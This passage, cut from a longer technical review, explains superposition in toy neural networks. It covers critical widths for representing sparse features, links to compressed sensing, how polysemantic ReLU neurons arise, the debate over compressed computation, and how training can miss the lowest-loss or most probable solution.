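| 200 | 0.02 | 3.9 | 782 | 13 |

The boundary is at a compression ratio of n/m = 1/(p log(1/p)), so the density p alone determines how many features per dimension a layer can represent before it starts to leave some out. Bal's network had eight features per dimension at a density of 0.01, well below the estimated limit of 22, and it represented every feature. This is only a rough check, because the formula assumes many active features and the network had 1.6 on average.

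### How well the estimate fits

Guo and colleagues trained networks over a grid of widths and values of Ē and plotted r/n as a phase diagram. When they divided each width by Ē log(n/Ē), the critical points for different Ē coincided. This supports the formula's dependence on Ē but doesn't test its constant factor.

They did not try to locate m* precisely. In one comparison at Ē = 50, they count networks at least 350 wide as representing every feature, so the true m* is at most 350, compared with an estimate of 265. If the constant is the same at Ē = 10, m* is at most about 90, compared with an estimate of 69.

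The constant is the weakest part of the derivation because the formula for L_rep assumes small crosstalk. At a width of 265, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the formula's best bias would be −1.6, which is larger in magnitude than the average active value. The factor 4σ²/(v̄² + σ²) also makes m* increase as active values become more spread out, whereas the critical width of the trained networks decreased.

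A fuller version of the calculation, which Guo and colleagues call the partial random projection approximation, avoids these problems. It assumes that one group of features has vectors of equal length and equal biases while another group has no vectors, and then numerically finds the group size, length and bias that give the lowest loss. The result follows the measured r/n and the boundary in the phase diagram, and it correctly predicts the direction of spread's effect. Since the calculation involves no training, the agreement suggests that leaving out some of a set of identical features is the best solution for a narrow layer rather than a failure of training.

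Training causes one small departure from the optimum. The best bias for a dropped feature is the feature's average value, but in trained networks the bias usually ends up below zero. The ReLU then outputs zero for every input, so the bias has no gradient and stays negative. The extra loss is only p² per feature.

### The loss on either side

Far below the critical width, most features have no vector, so the loss per feature is close to the loss from dropping a feature, 4Ē/(3n). This loss grows in proportion to Ē and falls only slowly as width increases. Far above the critical width, the loss is L_rep, which halves when the width doubles and grows roughly with the square of Ē. Guo and colleagues' trained networks showed both patterns.

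The short formulas also give the loss in between. It is U(1 − m/(2m*)) below m* and U·m*/(2m) above, where U is the loss from dropping a feature. The writer calculated the table from these expressions for Ē = 50, with each loss as a share of U.

| Width m | Loss with the best sharing | Loss with dedicated dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 88% | 99% |
| 132 | 75% | 99% |
| 265 (m*) | 50% | 97% |
| 530 | 25% | 95% |
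| 1,060 | 12% | 89% |

At m*, the two expressions have the same value and slope, and only the curvature changes. In the two-feature case, the slope jumped where one arrangement replaced another.

The loss curve bends only gently, so it is a poor guide to whether a network is leaving features out. Guo and colleagues also trained networks that could not drop individual features, because all their feature vectors had to have the same length, and the loss of these networks bends in a similar way. One has to look at the weights to see whether some features have no vector.

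*The Persian Rug* derived the same scaling earlier by a different route. Large networks trained on identical features treat them all alike statistically, even though the weights look random. The loss therefore depends on only three numbers: the shared diagonal entry, the shared bias and the size of the crosstalk. For feature values between 0 and 1, the loss per feature is about p/3 in extremely narrow layers. Once m/n is much larger than p, the loss is of order p²n/m, up to logarithmic factors. To check that nothing else matters, the paper built weights directly from a regular matrix of plus and minus ones and optimised only the diagonal and the bias. These weights had almost the same loss as trained networks.

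The two papers disagree about narrow layers, but not about layers above the critical width. *The Persian Rug* reports that differences between the diagonal entries fade as the number of features grows, at every density and width in its plots. Guo and colleagues find two distinct groups with 10,000 features. The separate decoding matrix in *The Persian Rug* might explain the difference, but neither paper tests this.

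In that range, Guo and colleagues' predictions are slightly too high because the crosstalk in trained networks is not quite normally distributed. Large positive values, which are the ones that get past the bias and the ReLU, are rarer than in a normal distribution. The discrepancy disappears as m/n approaches zero.

### Common features and rare features

Guo and colleagues also let some features be active more often than others, with the probability of the i-th most frequent feature proportional to i^(−ε). At ε = 0, all features are equally frequent. At ε = 0.2, with 10,000 features, the most frequent feature is active about five times as often as the average, and the rarest about 0.8 times as often.

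As the layer widens, the most frequent features get vectors first and the rarest get them last. The critical width therefore rises with ε, even though the mean number of active features stays the same. Representing a rare feature reduces the loss less, but its readout still picks up crosstalk from other features while it is inactive.

Jain's networks, which left out the most frequent features, do not contradict this if those features were active on most inputs. In the power-law experiments with Ē = 10 and ε = 0.2, even the most frequent feature is active on only about 0.5% of inputs.

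Above the critical width, more frequent features take up more of the layer. They have higher leverage scores, and therefore less crosstalk, as well as slightly shorter vectors and less negative biases. The loss falls as ε rises. A calculation that treats all represented features alike predicts no fall in the limit of a wide layer with many active features, so the uneven division of space probably causes it. Guo and colleagues support this explanation with an expansion around the equal-frequency solution. The expansion correctly predicts the direction of every change but overestimates the sizes, because it assumes that frequencies differ only slightly.

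The transition is well defined up to an ε of about 1, but the critical width stops being useful for steeper distributions. At ε = 2, the lengths vary continuously from the most frequent feature to the rarest, even in narrow layers, so there are no separate groups to count.

The mean number of active features alone does not determine the critical width for correlated features either. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues kept Ē at 20 and raised the variance of the number of active features per input from about 20, its value for independent features, towards 200. The critical width increased, because inputs with many active features have much more crosstalk. Below the critical width, the loss hardly changed, since the loss added by dropping a feature depends only on how often that feature is active. The trend must eventually reverse, because one dimension would be enough if all features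 were always active together with the same value.

### The match with compressed sensing

The expression Ē log(n/Ē) also appears in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a signal with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements. A classical result is that a signal with n entries, k of them nonzero, can be recovered from on the order of k log(n/k) random linear measurements. Elhage and colleagues had already pointed to this theory in connection with superposition. Guo and colleagues note that Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) also use the bound in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*.

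The two results describe different events. In compressed sensing, the decoder solves an optimisation problem for each input, typically finding the entries that fit the measurements and have the smallest total absolute value. With enough measurements, it recovers the input exactly. The ReLU output model decodes with one matrix multiplication, one bias and one ReLU. At m*, giving every feature a vector becomes worthwhile, but by the short formula the model still has half its original loss.

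A better activation function would not close this gap. *The Persian Rug* proves that when crosstalk acts as normally distributed noise, any decoder that treats each output separately has a loss of at least order p²n/m for rare features. This holds even if the decoder is given the set of active features, because the noise still obscures their values. By the comparison used above, such a decoder could at most remove the logarithm from m*, leaving it proportional to Ē.

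Ivanitskiy and colleagues study a problem closer to this model. They keep the same decoder but use given feature vectors instead of training them, and let each feature be either 0 or 1. They require only that each output be nonzero exactly when its feature is active. If all vectors have length 1, the bias can be set so that the value entering the ReLU is ½ for an active feature and −½ for an inactive one, plus crosstalk with mean zero. Every output is then correct as long as the crosstalk in each readout is below ½ in absolute value.

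The logarithm appears because this must hold for all n readouts at once. The crosstalk has a variance of at most about Ē/m, and the largest of n such values is typically around √(2 log n) standard deviations. For vectors that are evenly spread and overlap little, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that recovery succeeds with high probability when Ē is well below m/log n. Their bound has log n instead of the log(n/Ē) in the critical width because it requires every output to be right, while a squared-error loss allows occasional mistakes.

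Guo and colleagues suggest on this basis that a network stops representing every feature at about the width where a single thresholding step stops working. The evidence supports similar scaling for the two widths, but not that they are close in value. For 10,000 features with 50 active on average, the theorem guarantees a 99% chance of full recovery only at widths of at least 5,800, about 22 times the estimated m* of 265. This is a sufficient condition, so recovery may well succeed in much narrower layers, and the theorem doesn't show where it fails.

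These guarantees are for randomly chosen sets of active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that if recovery has to work for every possible set, the number of active features can grow only in proportion to about √m, even when all pairs of vectors overlap equally and as little as possible. With such an arrangement of 50 features in 25 dimensions, their formula guarantees recovery of any three active features. They also show an input with six active features that this kind of arrangement recovers correctly, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. With an unlucky choice of four features, the overlaps can add up instead.

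## From shared dimensions to polysemantic neurons

The boundaries so far concern dimensions, and a dimension doesn't have to align with a neuron. In the earlier example, two features are rotated by 45°, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each feature still has a capacity of 1, but if the two coordinates are neurons, both neurons are polysemantic.

Whether this rotation does harm depends on what the neurons do with their input. Suppose each neuron applies a ReLU, and only the second feature is active, with value 0.8. The neurons receive −0.57 and 0.57, and the ReLU turns −0.57 into zero. Reading back with the same weights then gives 0.4 for both features instead of the correct 0 and 0.8. If the features lay along the axes, the ReLU would change nothing, because feature values are never negative.

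The same reasoning, which is the writer's own, also applies to wider layers. A feature passes through the ReLUs unchanged only if none of its weights is negative. Two vectors without negative entries are orthogonal only if they share no neurons. So if m features each have a dedicated dimension in a layer of m ReLU neurons, each must also have a dedicated neuron.

Some activation functions do not have this effect. In the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues, the squares of the neurons' inputs add up to the squared length of the vector of those inputs, which rotation does not change. A feature in this model can therefore have a capacity of 1 without having its own neuron.

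Some tasks also call for mixing. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of multiplying two independent inputs, which a network can do through the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

by approximating each square with ReLU neurons. A trained network with four neurons learned an approximation of this kind. A researcher who varied one input at a time would find neurons that respond to both x and y, although a layer of four neurons has ample room for two inputs. One could also argue that x + y and x − y are the natural features here.

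The same post suggests that sparsity weakens the tendency of features to align with neurons. Alignment may improve the output only on inputs where two features are active together. If those inputs are rare, regularisation or gradient noise can outweigh the improvement.

### Ten features in five neurons

To see how neurons fill up as features become rarer, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the narrow layer of their model:

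h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

They used ten features and five neurons, with each feature 0.75 times as important as the one before. These small networks were hard to optimise, so for each setting they trained 1,000 and kept the one with the lowest loss. The sequence below describes only the networks they kept, although the other runs often ended in similar solutions. The densities are approximate, and the feature totals come from adding up the descriptions of the codes.

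| Density | Monosemantic neurons | Polysemantic neurons | Features represented | What the polysemantic neurons hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 0 | 5 | – |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 features |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 5 features |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 6 features |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 8 features |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 features, each using a pair of neurons |

The most important features keep their own neurons longest, just as they kept their own dimensions longest in the ReLU output model. Monosemantic and polysemantic neurons occur side by side at densities between about 0.1 and 0.5.

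A single dimension in the ReLU output model can hold an antipodal pair of features, but a single ReLU neuron cannot, because it outputs zero whenever the feature with the negative weight is active alone. Sharing therefore requires at least two neurons. One feature activates both neurons, another only the first, and a third only the second, giving the binary codes 11, 10 and 01. The weight vector of the 11 feature is orthogonal to those of the other two features, which point in opposite directions.

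These three features score 1, 1/2 and 1/2 under the capacity formula. The 11 feature has a full dimension but no neuron of its own. Its capacity overstates how well the layer isolates it, because the formula ignores the hidden ReLU. With weights of (0.71, 0.71) for the 11 feature and (1, −1) for the 10 feature, each reads back correctly when active alone. But when the 10 feature has value 1, the ReLU removes the negative input to the second neuron, and 0.71 leaks into the readout of the 11 feature. The output bias has to suppress this leak.

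Elhage and colleagues found no simple explanation for the code at a density of 0.15. At 0.12, one of the four shared neurons seems to separate important features from unimportant ones. Each important feature also uses two of the other three neurons, and each unimportant feature uses one, giving three features of each kind. At densities of 0.05 to 0.08, the code has a fifth neuron. Each important feature then uses three of the remaining four neurons, and each unimportant feature uses one, giving four features of each kind.

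In the sparsest networks, each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, one for each feature, so each neuron responds to four features. Two different pairs share at most one neuron, so an active feature switches on both neurons of its own pair but at most one of any other pair. A negative output bias can use that difference. Elhage and colleagues expect that with more than ten features, even greater sparsity would eventually produce denser codes.

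The two-feature formula from the ReLU output model allows a rough comparison between neurons and dimensions. For five dimensions and the same importances, it predicts that features 5 and 6 start to share a dimension below a density of 0.52, and that the last dedicated dimension disappears below 0.13. The neurons change at densities close to these. But at a density of 0.15, antipodal pairs would let five dimensions represent nine features, while the five neurons represent seven. The hidden ReLU seems to have more effect on how many features fit than on the density at which sharing starts.

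### How the model avoids its hidden ReLU

Elhage and colleagues point out a serious weakness in this model. Its only task is to reproduce the input, so the hidden ReLU never helps. The ReLU only restricts the available codes, and training bypasses it whenever possible.

A bias on the hidden neurons is enough to make the layer behave linearly. In the rotated example at the start of this section, adding 0.71 to the first neuron's input keeps that input from falling below zero. Output biases of −0.5 and 0.5 then cancel the shift, and the layer recovers both features perfectly. The rotation again does no harm, so monosemantic neurons have no advantage.

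Leaving out the hidden bias, as the equations above do, works only for small models. With many features, a network can average over them to create a substitute for the bias. Elhage and colleagues used only five neurons partly for this reason. The sequence of codes is therefore good evidence of what ReLU neurons can represent, but weaker evidence of what they do in a layer that needs its nonlinearity.

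### Neurons that compute absolute values

Their next model does need it. The input values now range from −1 to 1 when a feature is active, and the network has to output the absolute value of each. The weights into and out of the hidden layer are separate:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

An exact solution uses two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, training found this solution, up to a rescaling of the weights that leaves the output unchanged. Each feature had one neuron that responded to its positive values and another that responded to its negative values.

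Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 100 features and 40 neurons, each feature 0.8 times as important as the one before. Dedicated neurons could handle only 20 of the features without error.

| Density | Neurons in the trained network |
|---|---|
| 1 | All monosemantic |
| 0.3 | All monosemantic |
| 0.1 | A few slightly polysemantic |
| 0.03 | A small number highly polysemantic, holding features of low importance |
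| 0.01 | More polysemantic neurons, alongside monosemantic ones |
| 0.003 | Polysemantic neurons respond to still more features |
| 0.001 | All highly polysemantic |

They judged by eye how polysemantic each neuron was, so the table is more reliable for the order of events than for exact boundaries. The order matches that of the earlier model, but sharing begins at much lower densities. For two features whose importances differ by a factor of 0.8, the storage formula gives a threshold density of 0.53, but every neuron in the computing network was still monosemantic at a density of 0.3.

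A small calculation suggests why sharing neurons works less well for computing features than for storing them. Suppose one neuron handles the positive side of feature 1 and the negative side of feature 2, with input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1 to both. If feature 1 is active alone with value 0.5, the neuron adds 0.5 to both outputs, although the second should be zero. Likewise, if feature 2 is active alone and negative, the neuron adds an error to the first output. Because these errors occur when only one feature is active, they are proportional to the density p. The gain from computing the extra side of feature 2 is also proportional to p, so making the features rarer doesn't make this simple kind of sharing worthwhile.

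The trained networks used a more elaborate pattern, which Elhage and colleagues call asymmetric superposition. In their example, the input weights are 2 and −½ and the output weights are ½ and 2. Each feature's own output is still correct, because 2 × ½ = 1. But feature 1 adds four times its value to feature 2's output, while feature 2 adds only a quarter of its value to feature 1's output.

A second neuron removes the larger error by strongly inhibiting the output of feature 2 when feature 1 would have pushed it up. That output falls below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero, which is correct when feature 2 is absent. The large error now occurs only when both features are active, with a probability proportional to p². The small leak remains, but because it is only a quarter of the value, it adds a sixteenth as much squared error. With this pattern, greater sparsity does favour sharing.

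Elhage and colleagues analyzed a network with two such pairs of neurons. They believe the few weights that did not fit the pattern acted as small biases for particular conditions.

Many neurons in the intermediate networks had one feature with a large weight and one or more others with small weights. The strongest activations of such a neuron come almost entirely from the main feature, while its weaker activations come from a mixture of features. A researcher who looked only at the inputs that activate a neuron most would therefore mistake some polysemantic neurons for monosemantic ones.

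### The dispute over compressed computation

More recent research has examined whether networks learn to share neurons on other computing tasks. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the term compressed computation for a network that performs more computations than it has neurons. In its example, a network with 50 ReLU neurons is trained to output x_i + ReLU(x_i) for each of 100 input features. A skip connection carries the input directly to the output, so the neurons apparently only need to compute the ReLU part.

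Dedicated neurons would compute 50 of the 100 ReLUs exactly and miss the rest. The trained network had a lower loss than this baseline, which looked like evidence of computation in superposition. In computation in superposition, functions share neurons, so a layer can compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. But the original paper raised the possibility that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

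Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the low loss to the skip connection. The network stores its 100 inputs as fixed random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. These directions are only nearly orthogonal, so the skip connection delivers each input mixed with traces of the others. The neurons have to correct for the traces too, so the task they actually face is

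y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the mixing matrix M holds the corrections.

Bhagat and colleagues trained networks directly on this version of the task, which let them vary M. When M was zero, the networks did not beat the baseline on sparse inputs. When M was random, the loss fell as M's entries grew, up to a standard deviation of about 0.03. When they took a network trained with the mixing term and continued training it without the term, its loss immediately returned to the baseline.

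At densities above about 0.2, the networks tended to give 50 features one neuron each and largely ignored the others. Below about 0.05, combinations of neurons represented all 100 features, each at around 70% of full strength. This pattern in the neurons matches what sparsity seems to predict, but the sharing lowered the loss only because of the mixing term.

The writer's own calculation shows why dedicated neurons are hard to improve on here. When each input has one positive feature, the network's responses to the 100 features form a 100 × 100 matrix, which would ideally have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Because the output is a linear function of 50 neurons, the network's matrix has a rank of at most 50. The total squared error for any matrix of that rank is at least 50, and computing 50 features while dropping the other 50 already achieves this minimum.

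Shared neurons can therefore match dedicated neurons on such inputs but not outperform them. When two features are active at once, a negative value can cancel part of a positive one inside a shared neuron, which is probably why training produces dedicated neurons. The absolute-value model avoids this limit because it applies a ReLU to its outputs.

The mixing term also moves the limit. With it, the ideal responses to single positive features include M, and some directions of the combined matrix are stronger than others. Fifty neurons can capture the 50 strongest directions and miss only the weaker ones. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons' weights lay mostly in those 50 directions.

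### A loss that penalises large errors

Changing the loss can make the same layer share its neurons among features. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) kept the 100 features and 50 neurons but removed the skip connection, which also removed the mixing term. At a density of 0.02, two features are active on average. With the usual squared error, the network reached the baseline solution, learning half of the features and ignoring the rest. When they raised the errors to the fourth power instead, it learned all 100 about equally well.

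The fourth power favours many small errors over a few large ones. One error of 1 and four errors of 0.5 have the same total squared error, but their fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.25 respectively. Every exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, spread the errors almost evenly. On the fourth-power loss, the baseline did 28 times worse than the trained network, and still 26 times worse when it could add a constant to the outputs it ignores.

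Each feature in the trained network activates five to seven neurons, and each neuron responds to 10 to 12 features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call a feature's set of neurons its codeword. They tested whether the codeword identifies the feature by moving the activations produced by one feature onto the neurons of another feature with an equally long codeword. In every case, the strongest output then belonged to the second feature.

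Which features share a neuron has little effect on the loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the learned codewords with random codewords of five neurons each, arranged so that every neuron had the same number of features and the codewords overlapped as little as possible. With only three other numbers fitted, the loss was 1.12 times the trained network's. The learned codewords, reduced to the same three numbers, gave 1.13 times. A neuron in such a layer responds to about 11 features, which need not have anything in common.

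An active feature comes through at about 0.81 of its true value. The same limit on rank explains this well. Suppose the network's response matrix is as evenly spread as a rank of 50 allows, and an active feature comes through at a fraction u of its value. The leaks into the other 99 outputs then have squares that add up to u², and the fourth-power error per feature is

(1 − u)⁴ + u⁴/99

which is smallest at u = 0.82. A higher value would reproduce the active feature better but increase every leak. This idealised solution has a squared error of 0.71 per feature, against an average of 0.5 for dedicated neurons. So by the usual measure, the network that shares its neurons is the worse one, at least when only one feature is active.

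Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's comparison of errors for individual features does not show this, because it covers only inputs on which the feature is positive and so leaves out leaks into absent features. Their comparison of the fourth-power loss includes those leaks. Whether the network benefits from computing in superposition thus depends on how one counts errors. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes the dispute as one about which decoder a trained network maintains. The limit on rank supports that reading, since it comes from the linear readout.

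*Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* found similar codes on a task with a different loss. The network received a few active tokens from a large vocabulary and had to give each of them the same probability. Training assigned each token its own set of neurons, and a token got a high probability when all the neurons in its set were on. Occasionally the active tokens together switched on every neuron in an absent token's set, so the absent token got about the same probability as the active ones. Bloom filters, which are data structures for checking whether an item belongs to a set, make the same kind of error. The post does not fully explain how the trained network works, but the weights clearly separate into two groups, as in the network trained on fourth powers.

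Theory had suggested such codes before anyone found them in trained networks. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer that computes the logical AND of every pair of n sparse on/off features with only about n^(2/3) neurons, apart from logarithmic factors. For 1,000 features, the layer computes 499,500 ANDs with on the order of 100 neurons, multiplied by those factors. Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that a network needs at least on the order of √(n log n) neurons for tasks such as permuting n features. Both results concern what weights can achieve and do not establish whether training finds such weights.

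A small neuron count is not enough to identify the mechanism a network uses. *Compressed Computation* (2025) argues that it is hard to distinguish computation in superposition from compressed computation in earlier toy models, whose hidden layers are narrower than their inputs. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) adds that claims about computation in superposition should specify the kind of accuracy. A layer with very many outputs can have a tiny average error rate and still get at least one output wrong on most inputs.

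### Random rotations and single-feature neurons

In *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders*, rarer features go with the random rotation mentioned earlier and with polysemantic neurons, as in the models above. The abstract can seem to contradict this because it places the random rotation below a critical "sparsity level", above which each neuron responds to one feature. The paper defines sparsity level as the probability that a feature is nonzero, which is the density p used here, so a lower level means rarer features.

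The set-up also differs in that the features take positive and negative values, each neuron outputs only the sign of its input, and the decoder is linear. The main experiment has 200 features and 200 neurons, so no feature has to share a neuron. A rotation also keeps the features' directions orthogonal, so the encoder has no superposition even though the neurons become polysemantic.

The switch depends on how much variance a neuron's output of +1 or −1 can account for. Suppose each feature is active with probability p and equals +1/√p or −1/√p when active, so its variance is 1. A dedicated neuron then accounts for a fraction p of its feature's variance. It does badly on rare features because its output cannot indicate that the feature is absent. A rotated neuron receives a sum of many features, which is approximately normally distributed. The sign of a normal variable accounts for 2/π of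 its variance, so dedicated neurons are better only when p is above about 0.64.

The trained networks matched this prediction. At a density of 0.3, the encoder was a random rotation, with a loss close to 0.36, whereas dedicated neurons would have had a loss of 0.7. At a density of 0.7, each neuron responded to one feature and the loss was close to 0.3.

With fewer neurons than features, both solutions lose accuracy in the same proportion, so the threshold is the same at every width up to the number of features. Adding a trainable nonlinearity after the decoder moved the threshold only slightly, to about 0.67 in the experiment with 200 neurons. The nonlinearity improved the rotated solution by letting it exploit the sparsity of the data.

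The distribution of values matters more than either change. When active values are drawn from a normal distribution, a dedicated neuron accounts for only 2p/π of the variance, where p is the density, which is below 2/π at every density under 1. Even dense features of this kind end up in polysemantic neurons. Dog photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, behaved the same way after processing to equalise variances, remove correlations and blank out random pixels.

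Even where dedicated neurons were better, training reached them only after a plateau. At a density of 0.8, the loss first fell to the level of a random rotation, stayed there, and then dropped to the level of dedicated neurons. The plateau lasted longer at densities closer to the threshold. If training stopped on the plateau, the network would not reach the better solution of one feature per neuron.

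## When training misses the optimum

The solution that training reaches can differ from the one with the lowest loss and from the one that is most probable, in the Bayesian sense, for a given number of training examples. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared all three for six features in two dimensions and found that they differed.

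### Six features in two dimensions

They used the ReLU output model with exactly one feature active on each input, at a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This is the limit as features become very rare, excluding inputs with no active features. They derived an exact formula for the loss in this setting and proved that several regular polygons are critical points, where the gradient is zero and training can stall.

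The table lists four of these solutions. The third differs from the second only in the bias of the feature without a vector, which equals that feature's average value, 1/12.

| Solution | Loss | Most probable solution | Reached by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two antipodal pairs, two outputs always zero | 0.111 | Unclear, because the sampling is unreliable below 400 examples | Yes |
| Pentagon, sixth output always zero | 0.069 | From about 400 to 600 examples | Yes |
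| Pentagon, sixth output at its average when the feature is absent | 0.062 | Never above 400 examples | Yes |
| Hexagon | 0.048 | Above about 600 to 700 examples | No |

The hexagon has the lowest loss of the solutions that Chen and colleagues classified, although they do not claim to have found every critical point.

The Bayesian answer depends on the amount of data. A posterior assigns probability to every setting of the weights, according to how well that setting explains the training examples and how plausible it was beforehand. A type of solution becomes more probable if its loss is low, but also if many nearby settings work about as well. With N for the number of training examples, Chen and colleagues compare solutions by their free energy, approximately

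F ≈ N·L + λ log N + c

The solution with the lowest F gets most of the probability. L is the loss, c is a constant estimated from the prior, and λ is the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the weights have to be set. For the pentagons and the hexagon, λ is half the number of independent directions in which changing the weights raises the loss.

The network has 12 weights and 6 biases, or 18 parameters. In the hexagon, only an overall rotation leaves the loss unchanged, so 17 directions affect the loss and λ is 17/2, or 8.5. In the pentagon with a silent sixth output, the sixth feature's two weights and its bias can also vary within limits without changing the loss. That leaves 14 directions, so λ is 7.

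As the number of examples N grows, the loss term N·L grows faster than the complexity term λ log N, so the hexagon's lower loss eventually outweighs its greater complexity. The formula predicts this switch at 601 examples. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, using ten datasets for each value of N, and found the switch between 600 and 700 examples. The method failed at 4,000 examples because the sampling chains rarely left the solution where they started.

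In one set of gradient descent runs, Chen and colleagues started near two antipodal pairs and trained on 1,000 examples, enough for the posterior to favour the hexagon. Only about a quarter of the 30 runs moved from one critical point to another. Some of these reached a pentagon, but none went from a pentagon to a hexagon. Chen and colleagues chose the starting point to make jumps easy to see, so the runs do not show how often ordinary training would find the hexagon.

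Chen and colleagues conjecture that every jump in training corresponds to a jump in the posterior as data accumulates. Their analysis supports this for most of the jumps they saw and is inconclusive for two. The reverse does not hold, since the posterior moves from the pentagon to the hexagon and no one has seen training do so.

Elhage and colleagues had already observed jumps in a larger network, whose features all ended up in antipodal pairs. They tracked each feature's capacity during training and saw some capacities jump from one value to another, with the loss dropping at the same moments. They suspect that the smooth loss curves of large models consist of many such small jumps. If so, a network stopped early can have capacities at well-defined fractions that still differ from those it would reach with full training.

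### Less sparse inputs

Neubauer and Assis extended the six-feature experiment to inputs with several active features. In each input, one randomly chosen feature is on, and each of the other five is off with probability S. At S = 1, exactly one feature is active, as in the experiments of Chen and colleagues. Because one feature is always on, S differs somewhat from the sparsity used elsewhere. At S = 0.811, each feature is active on about 32% of inputs rather than 19%.

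For each of ten values of S, 400 networks were trained, half starting from a hexagon and half from a noisy version of two antipodal pairs. The table describes the best networks found by the number of corners in the outline of their feature vectors. The middle column is calculated from S.

| S | Mean number of active features | Best solutions found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.964 to 1 | 1.0 to 1.2 | Hexagons |
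| 0.938 | 1.3 | A pentagon with one axis of symmetry |
| 0.892 | 1.5 | Pentagons and four-cornered shapes |
| 0.811 | 1.9 | Various four-cornered shapes |
| 0.671 | 2.6 | Triangles and four-cornered shapes |
| 0.426 | 3.9 | Five or six corners, with all biases positive |

As features become more common, the best shape first loses corners, which matches the earlier calculations. The last row has extra corners, but probably not because sharing has become useful again. In one run that started from a hexagon, the vectors slowly shortened while all the biases became positive. The result resembles the shrunken pentagon described earlier, which gains nothing from sharing.

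The starting point mattered most for very sparse inputs. The hexagon was best for these inputs, but runs that started from antipodal pairs seldom found it. At S = 0.993, the worst of these runs still had a four-cornered shape after 20,000 epochs, and the best had reached only a pentagon. A few extra runs suggested that runs with a larger step size would have found the hexagon more often.

Neubauer and Assis attribute most of the extra loss in these runs to "dead neurons", which in this model are outputs that are zero for every input. If a feature starts with a short vector and a large negative bias, its output stays at zero and provides no gradient to lengthen the vector. The trained network leaves the feature out, even where the best solution would represent it, and so looks the same as a network that is too narrow for all its features.

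Neubauer and Assis's hexagon also differs from that of Chen and colleagues in having vectors of length √2 and biases of −1, whereas the earlier hexagon has lengths of 1.32 and biases of −0.62. Neubauer and Assis explain that the earlier classification excluded their hexagon for a technical reason, but the inputs also differ, and each hexagon suits its own. Their active features always have the value 1, and their hexagon recovers a single active feature perfectly because that feature's output is 2 − 1 = 1 and its neighbours' outputs are 1 − 1 = 0. For values spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the same weights have a loss of 1/12, or 0.083, by the writer's calculation, which is worse than the earlier hexagon's 0.048 and the loss of either pentagon.

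### The same loss with different neurons

Training can also reach equally good solutions that use their neurons very differently. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, studied this with 512 features, each active on one input in 64, so eight are active on average. A fixed random projection compresses the features into 64 numbers. The network passes these numbers through a layer of ReLU neurons and is trained to recover all 512 features.

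So the features already overlap when they reach the network. Its neurons can still be monosemantic, and the number of neurons can vary independently of the 64 inputs. Jermyn and colleagues activated each feature alone at full strength and divided a neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses to all features. They counted the neuron as monosemantic if this ratio was above 0.999.

With 1,024 neurons, networks trained at different learning rates reached nearly the same loss. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had nearly monosemantic ones. Jermyn and colleagues weakly favour the view that these networks lie in separate basins of the loss, because the neurons changed less after the loss levelled off than they would expect if a path of equal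 loss connected the networks.

The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. This suggested starting every bias near −1. No neuron fired at first, so there was no gradient, but a small decay on the biases alone slowly raised them until neurons began to fire. Jermyn and colleagues switched the decay off for the second half of training, so the final networks minimised the ordinary loss. At every learning rate they tried, the networks were highly monosemantic and their loss was comparable to before.

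In sweeps over the initial bias, the method worked when the bias started below about −√p, which is −0.125 at a density p of 1/64. Between 30% and 50% of the neurons then became monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 per feature. A group of polysemantic neurons remained, about one per input dimension (33, 65 and 130 neurons for 32, 64 and 128 dimensions). Together these neurons computed a rough linear reconstruction of the features.

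Adding neurons lowered the loss until there were about as many neurons as features. Beyond that point, more neurons did little to lower the loss and mainly increased the number of monosemantic neurons. A second neuron for the same feature is still useful, because the pair can better distinguish the feature from interference that imitates it. However, computation grows in proportion to the number of neurons. When Jermyn and colleagues tried to save computation by removing connections at random, the loss rose so much that ordinary dense layers achieved a lower loss with the same amount of computation.

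Starting with a negative bias instead of one near zero made no discernible difference to the loss at 16 to 128 neurons, raised it slightly at 256 to 512 and lowered it above 512. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that polysemantic neurons help a network compensate for having too few neurons.

Whether more and less monosemantic solutions have the same loss also depends on the task. When the network had to output absolute values, the more monosemantic solutions had lower losses. Training reached them reliably only when it combined a negative initial bias with either a high learning rate or a slower decay of the biases.

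### Neurons shared by accident

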